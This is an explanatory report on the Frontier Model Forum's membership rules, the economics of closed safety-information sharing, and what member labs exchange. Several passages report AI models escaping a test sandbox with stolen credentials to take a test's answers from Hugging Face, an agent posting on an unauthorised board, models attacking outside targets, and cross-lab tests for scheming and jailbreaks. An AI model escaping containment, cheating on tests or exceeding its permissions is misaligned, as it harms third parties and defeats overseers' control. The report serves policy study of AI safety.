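# How restricted membership in frontier AI safety consortia affects information sharing

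## What frontier AI safety consortia are and who belongs to them

A frontier AI safety consortium is a body through which competing frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are at or near the highest current capability, cooperate on the safety and security of those models. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a US non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members share information about weaknesses in their models, attacks on those models and dangerous abilities found in testing. Non-members, such as small start-ups and government institutes, get from the consortium only what its members publish or choose to pass on. The terms of admission therefore also affect the many other people who build, study and regulate AI.

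### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023. The week before, the four had signed a set of voluntary commitments with the White House, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'* reported that the signatories agreed to test models before release and to share information about AI risks across the industry and with governments, academics and civil society. The founders' joint statement, published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, gave the FMF much the same task and listed a public library of model tests as an early project. Critics suspected that the companies were trying to head off stronger regulation. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said that "the regulation needs to come externally", from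 a government able to constrain the companies.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has expanded once, when Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, had written in *Year in Review* at the end of 2023 that it would open to new members in the new year. The FMF's *Publications* page, which runs to the end of July 2026, lists no members that joined later. In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities, according to the FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

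The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a 501(c)(6) organisation under US tax law. This category covers business leagues, such as trade associations and chambers of commerce, that further the common interests of an industry. Charities fall under a different section and must serve a public purpose. The FMF says that its work benefits the public and that it does not lobby, though the law would allow it to. It responds to government requests for comment, and it testified before a US House subcommittee in June 2026.

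The FMF's members also run it. Each company has one seat on the board, and four of the six directors named in the annual report hold jobs in policy or public affairs. The founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the FMF's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of company representatives.

Member fees pay for the FMF's work. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and programmes took between 55 and 61 per cent of spending. Split equally, the 2025 revenue would be $500,000 per company, though the real split may well be uneven. Research grants come from the separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The FMF took over its management after the first manager, the Meridian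 Institute, announced in June 2025 that it would close.

### Who qualifies

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a track record on safety. It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and to supporting the Forum's safety work financially for at least three years.

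The safety condition is the most detailed. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must give evidence of a review process that covers a model's whole lifecycle and could delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. These requirements mostly concern documents and procedures, and a company need not show that its review process has ever delayed or suspended a release.

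The definition of a frontier model has changed since the FMF was founded. In 2023 the founders defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, only one company at most could have a frontier model at a time, so the four founders could not all have qualified. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that companies have widely deployed for at least 12 months, judged either on a range of ordinary performance benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The FMF says it deliberately widened the definition to bring in more organisations with something to contribute.

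Suppose an invented company, Tarn, releases a general-purpose model in December 2026 that scores 70 on a basket of standard benchmarks. The strongest model on the market scores 85, but it came out in October 2026, and the rule compares Tarn's model only with models that have been in wide use for at least a year. If the best of those scores 60, Tarn has a frontier model. In October 2027 the 85-point model will have been out for a year and will enter the comparison, so Tarn will then need a model that scores above 85 to still have a frontier model.

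Several terms in the definition leave room for judgement. The FMF does not specify which benchmarks make up the range, or what happens when a model leads on some and trails on others. "Widely deployed" is also open to interpretation, because labs have begun to release their strongest models to a few chosen partners first. Anthropic did so in 2026 with a preview of its Mythos model, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. On a plain reading, such a release does not start the 12-month period, so the most capable model may not raise the standard that newcomers must meet.

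According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), legislators instead define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, with thresholds of 10^25 operations in EU law and 10^26 in California and New York. A fixed threshold is easy to check but slowly goes out of date, while the FMF's comparison stays current but requires someone to make it. A company can therefore fall under a frontier AI law without qualifying for the FMF, and vice versa.

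Tarn would need more than a frontier model to join. It would also have to publish a safety framework, set up a review process with the power to stop a launch, pay for outside research and commit to three years of fees. The capability condition is looser in one respect than the definition suggests, because a company needs the means to develop *or* deploy frontier models. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that they had needed to show they were "actively building toward or deploying" such models. That wording would cover a company whose own best model was not yet at the frontier. Tarn's application would then go to an organisation whose board consists entirely of its competitors' employees. Whether conditions like these shut out rivals is disputed.

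### Who is outside

The most prominent absentee is Elon Musk's xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026) lists the six members and notes that they include neither SpaceXAI, as the company was then called, nor any start-ups or smaller companies. By October the company had changed its name again, to SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI, *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network*, 2026). Inflection, which signed the White House commitments alongside the FMF's founders, never joined. The FMF's announcements mention no rejected applications, so outsiders cannot tell whether a non-member was rejected or never applied.

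No Chinese lab belongs to the FMF. The more likely obstacles are the safety conditions, politics, and the members' view that some Chinese labs are the source of attacks on their models. Lack of capability does not seem to be the reason. Meserole told Congress in 2026 that the lead of US models over foreign ones had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. A lab six months behind the leaders will normally beat every model that has been on the market for a year, which is all the FMF's definition requires.

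The membership criteria do not explicitly exclude developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Meta was already publishing the weights of its Llama models when it joined. The safety condition may still suit these developers poorly, because a developer that has released a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use, and so has little to review for much of the model's lifecycle. Universities do not develop or deploy models at this scale, and the criteria refer throughout to "member firms". Academics can take part as outside experts in working groups or as grant recipients.

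Nothing public suggests that the membership has changed since August 2026. The clearest recent evidence is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) release *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which names no new member. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.) *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) covered the release on 10 November. The release includes statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI but none from Meta. That omission is only weak evidence of a change, since the FMF still lists Meta on its membership page.

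Other consortia admit far more organisations. In February 2024 the FMF became a founding member of a US government consortium on AI safety, alongside civil society leaders and other AI experts, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance began on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August. Amazon and Microsoft contribute software to it, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Those three were planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

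### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes information sharing from the other two activities in its title, though people often use the term for any flow of safety news out of a company. In the brief, information sharing is a continuing and usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among several parties, in anticipation of trouble. Incident reporting is notifying an authority, usually as required by law, that a defined harmful event has occurred. Incident response is containing such an event, limiting the damage and recovering from it.

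An event from the summer of 2026 can be followed through all three. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, during an internal trial of their hacking ability. The models had used stolen credentials and software flaws unknown to the software's makers to take the test's answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

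Response here means halting the test, revoking the credentials and closing the holes on both companies' systems. The companies' own engineers, security staff and lawyers do this under time pressure, sometimes with hired investigators. Reporting depends on the law. If the escape met the legal definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI would have to notify the responsible authority within a set period. The information would flow one way, for oversight. Sharing would mean OpenAI telling other labs how the models got out, so that each could inspect its own test environments, and hearing in return what the others had found. This would clearly have been useful, since on 31 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

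Suppose the OpenAI models had probed the sandbox but failed to get out. Nobody would have been harmed, and the incident would probably have fallen below the reporting threshold. The FMF argues that voluntary sharing suits near-misses better than compulsory reporting does, and warns that companies would share less if joining a sharing forum exposed them to reporting duties. That is plausible, but the FMF has an interest in the matter because its members are among the companies that reporting laws bind. The same brief recommends defining reportable incidents narrowly, with input from those who must report.

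Who receives a report also depends on the channel a company uses. By May 2026, the FMF had tried out its sharing arrangement only among its six members. It was working to extend the arrangement to other frontier companies and was still exploring what it might share with governments. If OpenAI had reported a near-miss through the FMF at that point, the report would have reached the five other members but no public authority.

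## Why rivals share safety information and keep others out

Closed sharing groups such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) raise two economic questions: why competitors would share useful information with one another, and why they would withhold it from others. The closest work on the first question comes from computer security, where firms must decide whether to warn their rivals about attacks. Economists have studied the second since the 1960s through the theory of clubs.

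### Safety information as a club good

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can stop people from using it. A private good, such as a sandwich, is both rival and excludable, while a public good is neither. National defence is the standard example of a public good, which Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) also uses, since an army that protects some residents of an area protects their neighbours too.

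A club good lies between a private good and a public good. Many people can use it at once, but its owners can shut out non-members. The economist James Buchanan developed the idea in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) to work out how many people should share such a good. The members of a swimming pool, for example, split its cost, so each newcomer lowers the others' bills but makes the water more crowded. The best number of members is the one at which the saving from one more just equals the harm from the extra crowding. That number depends on the size of the pool, so the members have to choose both together.

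Suppose OpenAI gave the other FMF members a confidential account of how its models escaped from their sandbox in July 2026. The account would be a club good, because five labs could use it as easily as one and OpenAI could withhold it from everyone else. If any member published it, it would permanently become a public good, so keeping it within the group would depend on every member's discretion.

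An extra organisation can read a report without getting in the way of other readers, so a closed group makes economic sense for its members only if newcomers harm them in some other way. Leakage is one of several such harms when the group shares safety information. Every extra member is another organisation through which the material could reach attackers, journalists or competitors. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases involving CERT, a US government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws. In January 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services broke with CERT, accusing it of passing the firm's findings to third parties, including potential competitors. Around the same time a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted the details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

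Newcomers may also free-ride by using what others share and contributing nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists this lack of reciprocity as one reason firms keep quiet about attacks. A group can defend against free-riding by refusing or expelling members, and the FMF's participation and funding conditions seem to serve this purpose. Such conditions still leave a commercial risk, since useful information may make a newcomer a stronger competitor.

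Buchanan's model makes clubs look harmless because it assumes that people left out of one can form another that is just as good. That assumption is reasonable for swimming pools but much less so for safety information, whose value depends on who contributes it. A lab that the six FMF members turn away cannot assemble six other companies that have seen the same attacks on equally capable models. Even the much larger Open Secure AI Alliance started without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The size that suits a safety consortium's members may therefore be bad for everybody else.

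### Small groups and newcomers

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) showed that a member of a group will pay the entire cost of something that benefits the whole group if its own gain exceeds that cost. Suppose the research needed to block a new kind of jailbreak costs 10 and is worth 60 in total to the affected companies. If there are four equal companies, each gains 15, so any of them would do the research even if the others paid nothing. If there are thirty, each gains 2, so none would do it alone.

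Even small groups usually supply too little of a shared good. A company in the group of four stops when more research would cost it more than it gains, though the other three would still benefit. The member with the most at stake also does most of the work and the rest rely partly on it, a pattern that Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. In somewhat larger groups, no member would act alone but each would notice if another stopped contributing, and Olson thought the outcome was indeterminate. Large groups need compulsion, or a separate reward that only contributors receive. Access to the other members' findings can be such a reward, provided the group withholds it from those who give nothing.

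Olson's account of newcomers fits the AI industry well. Companies in a market want fewer rivals, because at a given price one company's extra sales reduce the others'. But they welcome every ally when they campaign for a tariff or lower taxes, because the benefit does not shrink as more companies share it. Olson expected organisations that pursue both kinds of aim to be ambivalent about newcomers. His example was trade unions, which appeal to working-class solidarity but also use apprenticeship rules to limit entry to their trades.

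Frontier labs have similar reasons both to admit rivals and to keep them out. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry through a loss of public trust and a new "AI winter", a collapse of interest and investment. A careless developer would bear only part of that harm, so each has a reason to cut corners, and developers need some way to police one another or share information. This favours wide membership, because a disaster at a lab outside the consortium would hurt the labs inside it. Those labs may even benefit most from educating a lab with a poor safety record. The FMF's requirement of a safety track record makes such a lab harder to admit, but it is easy to understand as a defence against leaks and free-riding.

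### Models of sharing between rivals

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on protecting their data. Each firm's chance of a breach falls as it spends more, and falls further if its partner spends money and shares what it learns. Firm i chooses its spending to minimise its total expected cost:

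P(x_i, θ_j x_j) × L_i + x_i

Here x is a firm's spending, θ is the fraction of its security information it shares, L is the loss from a breach, and P is the probability of a breach. The subscript j marks the partner.

In the simplest version, each dollar a partner spends on information it shares with the firm replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose that each firm would spend 10 on its own, and that an agreement obliges both to share half of the information their spending produces. Each then spends 6.67, a third less, because that plus half of the partner's 6.67 protects it as well as 10 did before.

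The agreement falls apart if nobody enforces it. If firm A stops sharing while firm B continues, B receives nothing and has to spend the full 10. A receives half of that, so it spends only 5 instead of 6.67. A saves money by breaking its word, and B has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues concluded that without further incentives the only equilibrium, the state in which neither firm can gain by changing course, is no sharing at all.

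In the model, sharing does not always make firms more secure. In one example, a firm with a potential loss of 100 cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 when its partner shares information, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.00185 to 0.00194. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on security than it loses through the extra risk. This matters more for AI than for these firms. If shared research let each lab do less of its own, and accidents mostly hurt people outside the labs, the members of a consortium could gain while the public became less safe.

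To remedy the broken promises, Gordon and colleagues suggested that the sharing organisation charge each member for the other's losses and pay each a fixed sum in return, so that each firm would care as much about the other's security as about its own. To set the right sums, the organisation would need to know how likely breaches are and how much they cost. Frontier labs have no record of the likelihood or cost of the catastrophes that worry them most.

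The model also assumes that a breach at one firm does not affect the other's losses. Gordon and colleagues chose this to exclude cases where a firm profits because customers leave its rival. The assumption also rules out a scandal at one company damaging all of them, and that risk is the main reason for AI labs to help each other.

Gal-Or and Ghose model two competing firms that sell similar products. The firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing exposes a firm to "leakage costs", because news of its breaches may get out and drive customers away. It also benefits the other firm, whose customers trust it more when they know it learns from a competitor.

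The firms share more when their products are closer substitutes. This counterintuitive result comes from the pricing stage. When firm A shares more, demand for firm B's product rises and B raises its price, which lets A charge more as well. The gain is greatest where price competition would otherwise be fiercest. Frontier labs sell similar products to many of the same customers, so by this reasoning, they should be unusually willing to share. Customers have less reason to welcome this, since firms share partly because it softens price competition.

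The result depends on the assumptions. If a competitor's disclosures take customers away from a firm instead of bringing it more, neither firm shares anything. The incentive to share also weakens when the information lowers the rival's cost per sale, because the rival can then cut its prices. Similarly, a cheaper way to screen every query for misuse would lower a competing lab's cost of serving each customer, while a warning about a new attack would not. Labs should therefore be more willing to share warnings than techniques that make safeguards cheaper to run.

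Gal-Or and Ghose also compared three ways of deciding how much firms share. Firms that decide separately share least. An alliance that maximises its members' joint profit shares more, and a planner who counts the benefit to customers as well would have them share more still. They concluded that governments should encourage firms to coordinate on security, as long as the law stops them from coordinating on prices.

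The two models differ mostly in how shared information affects a firm's own security spending. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, note that it replaces that spending in the first model and complements it in the second. Both effects occur in AI safety. A lab that learns of a jailbreak from a competitor doesn't have to discover it, but still has to check whether its own model is vulnerable and, if so, fix it.

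### An illustrative club

Both models start with two firms already in the group, so they leave out the decision to admit a firm. The following illustrative example adds that decision, and all its numbers are invented.

In a simple model of a sharing club, labs join one at a time, starting with the one that has the most to offer. Member i's findings are worth 10 × 0.6^(i−1) to each other member, so the first member's are worth 10, the second's 6 and the third's 3.6. The values fall because later members have less to add that the others don't already know. From one incumbent's point of view, every other member has an independent 0.02 probability of leaking the shared material, and the incumbent loses 100 if anyone leaks, however many do. A newcomer's leak therefore matters only if no other member has leaked, so the nth member adds an expected loss of 100 × 0.02 × 0.98^(n−2), or 2 × 0.98^(n−2).

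The incumbents admit a newcomer if its findings are worth more to each of them than the cost it adds. The last two columns of the table also include a commercial loss, explained below.

| Newcomer | Value of its findings to each incumbent | Added leak cost per incumbent | Admitted? | Leak cost plus commercial loss of 1 | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 6.00 | 2.00 | Yes | 3.00 | Yes |
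| 3rd | 3.60 | 1.96 | Yes | 2.96 | Yes |
| 4th | 2.16 | 1.92 | Yes | 2.92 | No |
| 5th | 1.30 | 1.88 | No | 2.88 | No |

If leaks are the only drawback to admitting a lab, the club admits the fourth lab and refuses the fifth. Refusing the fifth is inefficient because it would gain more than the four incumbents would lose. It would gain 21.76 from the other members' findings. If it too would lose 100 from a leak by any of the others, its expected loss from leaks would be 7.76, leaving a net gain of 14.00. The four incumbents would lose a total of 2.35.

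Olson observed that newcomers' dues can offset what existing members lose by admitting them. Here the fifth lab would have to pay each incumbent about 0.59. Sharing the club's running costs would also work. If these came to 12, split equally, a fifth member would pay 2.40 and save each incumbent 0.60, just enough to make admitting it worthwhile. Fees probably have little effect on admission at the FMF, because its budget is trivial for companies of its members' size, and a lower bill would hardly persuade them to accept a greater risk of leaks.

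Now suppose that each existing member also loses 1 in business whenever a lab joins, because the new lab uses what it learns to compete. The club still admits the second and third labs. The fourth would bring findings worth 2.16, but each existing member would lose 2.92 by admitting it, so the club stops at three.

A club with no commercial motive can also stop at three members. Without the commercial loss, and with the probability of a leak raised from 0.02 to 0.03, admitting the third lab adds 2.91 to the expected loss from leaks, less than the 3.60 its findings are worth. Admitting the fourth adds 2.82, more than the 2.16 its findings are worth. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the club's size whether its members are guarding against leaks or against competition. The difference matters because a leak is a real loss, whereas much of what incumbents lose to competition would go to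 the newcomer or to customers through lower prices.

A closed club, however, is poorly suited to fixing prices. Olson pointed out that companies that collude to keep prices high need almost every competitor to take part, since any company outside can expand its sales at the high price and take the gains. Price-fixers would therefore want capable labs such as xAI in the FMF. Since such labs are outside it, the more plausible commercial motive for keeping them out is to deny rivals something useful.

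### Public harm, unequal members and repeated dealing

The example counts only the labs' own gains and losses. A leak might also hurt the public, for instance by giving criminals a working jailbreak. Admitting the fifth lab would leave the five companies 11.65 better off in total and raise the chance of a leak by just under two percentage points. If a leak did the public somewhat more than 600 units of harm, about six times the harm to a member, keeping the fifth lab out would be the right decision after all. If the public harm were much greater, even a club of four would be too large, but its members would not notice this if they considered only their own gains and losses.

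The public also benefits when a consortium admits another lab, because a lab that learns how others contained a dangerous model is less likely to cause an accident with its own. Most of that benefit goes to people outside the consortium, so its members have little reason to consider it when deciding whom to admit. How much admission helps or harms the public depends on the information shared. A method for detecting deception in a model would do little harm if it leaked and much good if more labs used it, so guarding it as closely as a working jailbreak would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

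Sharing in the example is also uneven. In the club of four, the first lab gives each partner findings worth 10 and receives 11.76 in all, while the fourth gives each partner 2.16 and receives 19.60. The strongest member has the least to gain and the most reason to prefer a smaller circle. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (Sedenberg and Dempsey, 2018) reports such a case, in which eight of the largest US banks formed their own group within their industry's sharing centre. Gal-Or and Ghose found early indications, not yet included in their model, that firms better able to use shared information have weaker incentives to share their own. A lab's contribution does not always match its size. A small developer whose models work in other languages, or run on users' own machines, may see attacks that none of the leaders has met, and would then deserve a higher place in the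 queue than its benchmark scores suggest.

Real labs also deal with one another repeatedly, which is the best reason to doubt that free-riding must destroy sharing. Naghizadeh and Liu begin with a situation in which each firm does better by concealing its breaches, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all disclosed. If the firms play this game only once, none of them shares, as in Gordon and colleagues' model. Repeated play can make disclosure the better choice. Suppose each of six firms gains 4 from every other firm that discloses and loses 10 by disclosing itself. If all disclose, each firm gains a net 10 in every period. A firm that conceals while the others disclose gains 20 once, then nothing if the others permanently stop sharing with it. Concealing is then better only if the firm values a gain in the next period at less than half of the same gain now.

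That calculation assumes that everyone can see who is holding back, which is hard when the information is secret. Naghizadeh and Liu showed that sufficiently patient firms can sustain sharing without seeing this directly if they have a monitor that rates members' reports, even one that sometimes errs, or a channel for telling each other whom they suspect of cheating. In either case, members keep sharing because they would otherwise risk losing the others' cooperation. A group that cannot exclude anyone cannot use this threat against a single cheat. Judging members' honesty is probably also easier in a small group. This is a further reason for closed membership, besides preventing leaks and lost sales.

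The threat of losing future cooperation is weak against a company that cares little about the future, and some labs may expect the race for advanced AI to be decided within a few years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a related problem, in which two AI firms choose at each moment how fast to advance. The prospect of a return to all-out racing can keep both of them slower. But under one simple assumption about how danger grows, racing remains a possible equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

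## What the member companies share with each other

### The March 2025 agreement

Economic theory suggests that rivals will share warnings more readily than methods that help them compete, and that they will want protection against partners who misuse what they learn. The agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed in March 2025 fits both expectations. It covers three kinds of information, all about dangers, and limits what a company may do with anything it receives. The FMF has not published the agreement, so outsiders know its terms only from the FMF's summaries.

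The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year preparing the agreement. Its staff worked out the scope and legal protections with the members' technical experts and lawyers, and tested the idea on material that was already public. According to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), Anthropic had published several ways of jailbreaking models, and OpenAI reports on threats it had found. The FMF helped alert researchers in similar jobs at the other companies to these publications.

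The member companies share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended behaviour, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can tell each other who the attackers may be, how they get in and what technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

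The information must also concern risks specific to frontier models. The theft of a lab's payroll records would not qualify, since companies already have ordinary cybersecurity channels for that. The FMF argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams working on a given problem and gives them information they can act on.

In testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026) described the contract as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" that all six members have joined. The contract therefore seems to set rules for handling shared information without requiring any company to share.

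The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 lists nine purposes for which a member may use what another member tells it:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of attacks and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust its training for safety, for example by generating data that closes a known safety gap |
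| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design tests and simulated attacks that reveal safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research on responsible development and independent testing |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
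| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at spotting odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

The agreement bars all other uses. For example, if Anthropic gives Microsoft prompts that got a Claude model to explain a dangerous step in growing a virus, Microsoft may try them on its own models and train those models to refuse. It may not use the prompts to make its models better at biology or to help its sales staff argue that Claude is unsafe.

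The boundary between permitted and forbidden uses is harder to draw in training. A model that refuses every question about viruses is safe but useless to biologists. A company that learns exactly which questions are dangerous can make its model both safer and more helpful, and the added helpfulness attracts customers even though it comes from a permitted use. The FMF has not explained how anyone would detect a forbidden use inside the recipient's own systems or what the penalty would be.

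### What the FMF has disclosed

The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 is the fullest account of the exchange so far. It reports that the members have shared the information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and "enhanced safety protocols". The severity scale that the FMF published in November, which Ferreira covered, should make the jailbreaks in such repositories easier to compare.

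The FMF had also used the exchange to prepare material on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. For instance, a hospital pharmacist and a poisoner might ask the same question about lethal doses. The material included documents on how models should answer such prompts and datasets for testing whether they do. The FMF hoped to share more about it later in 2026. Its list of publications through July includes briefs on biological tools and on testing models in several languages, but none on dual-use prompts. The material may still be circulating privately, since the FMF considers some of its tools too sensitive to publish.

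In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) said, without giving an example, that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Its page *FMF Information Sharing* lists only three public statements about the exchange, from March 2025, February 2026 and May 2026.

None of the three gives the number of reports, their dates or the names of the companies that contributed, and the FMF does not describe what members held back. Its statements would be true whether six companies had exchanged hundreds of reports or two had supplied nearly everything. The difference matters because free-riding is the main problem economists expect in such groups. Delay also matters, because labs can protect themselves if another lab passes on a jailbreak within a day, but after three months it may already be on public message boards.

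Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the content of a jailbreak, but a weak reason to withhold totals. An attacker would learn nothing useful if the FMF announced, for example, that it had handled 40 reports from five companies with a typical delay of nine days. The FMF may have innocent reasons for not publishing totals, such as a reluctance to release small numbers from a new scheme. But the claim that the exchange works currently rests on the word of the FMF, which runs it.

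### Incidents

The agreement clearly covers attacks by outsiders on a member's model. The FMF's early briefings on OpenAI's threat reports dealt with this kind of material. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that members have also planned to use the FMF to share information on adversarial distillation, which is training a model on another company's outputs in violation of that company's terms of service.

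Much of this information also reaches the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists reports that Anthropic published in March and August 2025 on people who had tried to misuse Claude. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that Google publishes its findings on AI threats every quarter (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). Private sharing can be faster, and can include details that would help attackers if a company published them.

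The agreement covers a lab's own accidents less well. When OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, nobody was attacking the models, so the event did not count as a threat under the agreement. OpenAI could have reported the models' hacking ability as a capability of concern, and perhaps their willingness to cheat as a vulnerability. But the FMF's descriptions of the categories do not mention insecure test environments, alarms that staff missed, or slow responses, which are the details another lab would most need to avoid the same accident.

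The Hugging Face attack also had a precursor. Jackson and Ford (2026) reported in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that in late May a team at OpenAI had noticed an agent, a model that acts on its own to complete a task, posting on an unauthorised message board. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) recommends that members voluntarily share early warnings of this kind, but whether the other members heard about this one at the time is not public. The FMF told a government workshop in May 2026 that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, so it would have learned of the sighting only if OpenAI had chosen to pass it on.

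OpenAI eventually published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August 2026, with a technical report and a link to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The other five members of the FMF may have had a private briefing earlier, but the most detailed known disclosure of a lab's own failure was public.

### Evaluations

The agreement covers the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If a lab found that its new model could carry out a cyberattack unaided, it could tell the other members what the model did and how the lab tested it, and they could use this to improve their own tests. The datasets for dual-use prompts are the only evaluation material that the FMF has specifically mentioned. The agreement does not cover ordinary performance scores, and it probably does not cover tests for milder faults such as flattery and invented facts,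 which would be hard to describe as large-scale risks. Nothing in the FMF's descriptions indicates that members may test one another's models.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released (OpenAI, 2025, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface that paying customers use, and compared them with four of its own models. The companies relaxed some of the filters around their models that would have interfered with the tests. Both then published their results.

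Each company's models did better on some tests. On a test of whether a model would keep a password secret, both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly. The Claude models were also the best at following a developer's instructions when a user pressed them not to. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, although in one scenario they matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. When OpenAI tested how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and invented more. In tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims by deception, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's models showed weaknesses that included flattering users and cooperating with people who sought harmful help.

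OpenAI warned against drawing broad conclusions from these comparisons, because each company knew its own models better than the other's. For the test that set users' demands against developers' instructions, people had developed the prompts by trial and error on particular models, and OpenAI then ran them unchanged on the others. OpenAI had built the test to attack its own models, so Claude's good score partly reflects the lack of attacks tailored to Claude. Publishing the results also exposed the companies only mildly, since all the models were already on the market and OpenAI had by then launched GPT-5, which it said had improved on several of the faults.

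Even so, when a rival runs the tests, as in this exercise, the company that made the model cannot choose which of its faults come to light. The rival has strong reason to look for embarrassing faults, and some reason to be fair, because the other company is writing a report about it at the same time. In the FMF's exchange, each company decides what to report about itself. But that exchange reaches six companies instead of two, and it can carry material that nobody could responsibly publish, such as a working method for getting a model to help with nerve agents.

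Mutual testing needs access, which either side can withdraw. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access on 1 August 2025, before the results of their joint evaluation came out. Anthropic had found OpenAI engineers using Claude Code, its coding tool, to test GPT-5, and considered this a breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that it had used the access for ordinary benchmarking and safety work. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint evaluation, according to TechBriefly. That may well be true, but the two are hard to separate in practice, because access that lets a company look for safety faults in a competitor's model also lets it study the competitor's product.

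### Safety techniques

The agreement's three categories all cover problems, not solutions such as a better filter or a training method that makes a model harder to jailbreak. The list of permitted uses seems to assume that each company will use the warnings to build its own remedies. Yet the FMF says members have shared "enhanced safety protocols," which sound like remedies. Members may be sharing fixes along with the flaws, since an engineer who reports a jailbreak can easily add what stopped it.

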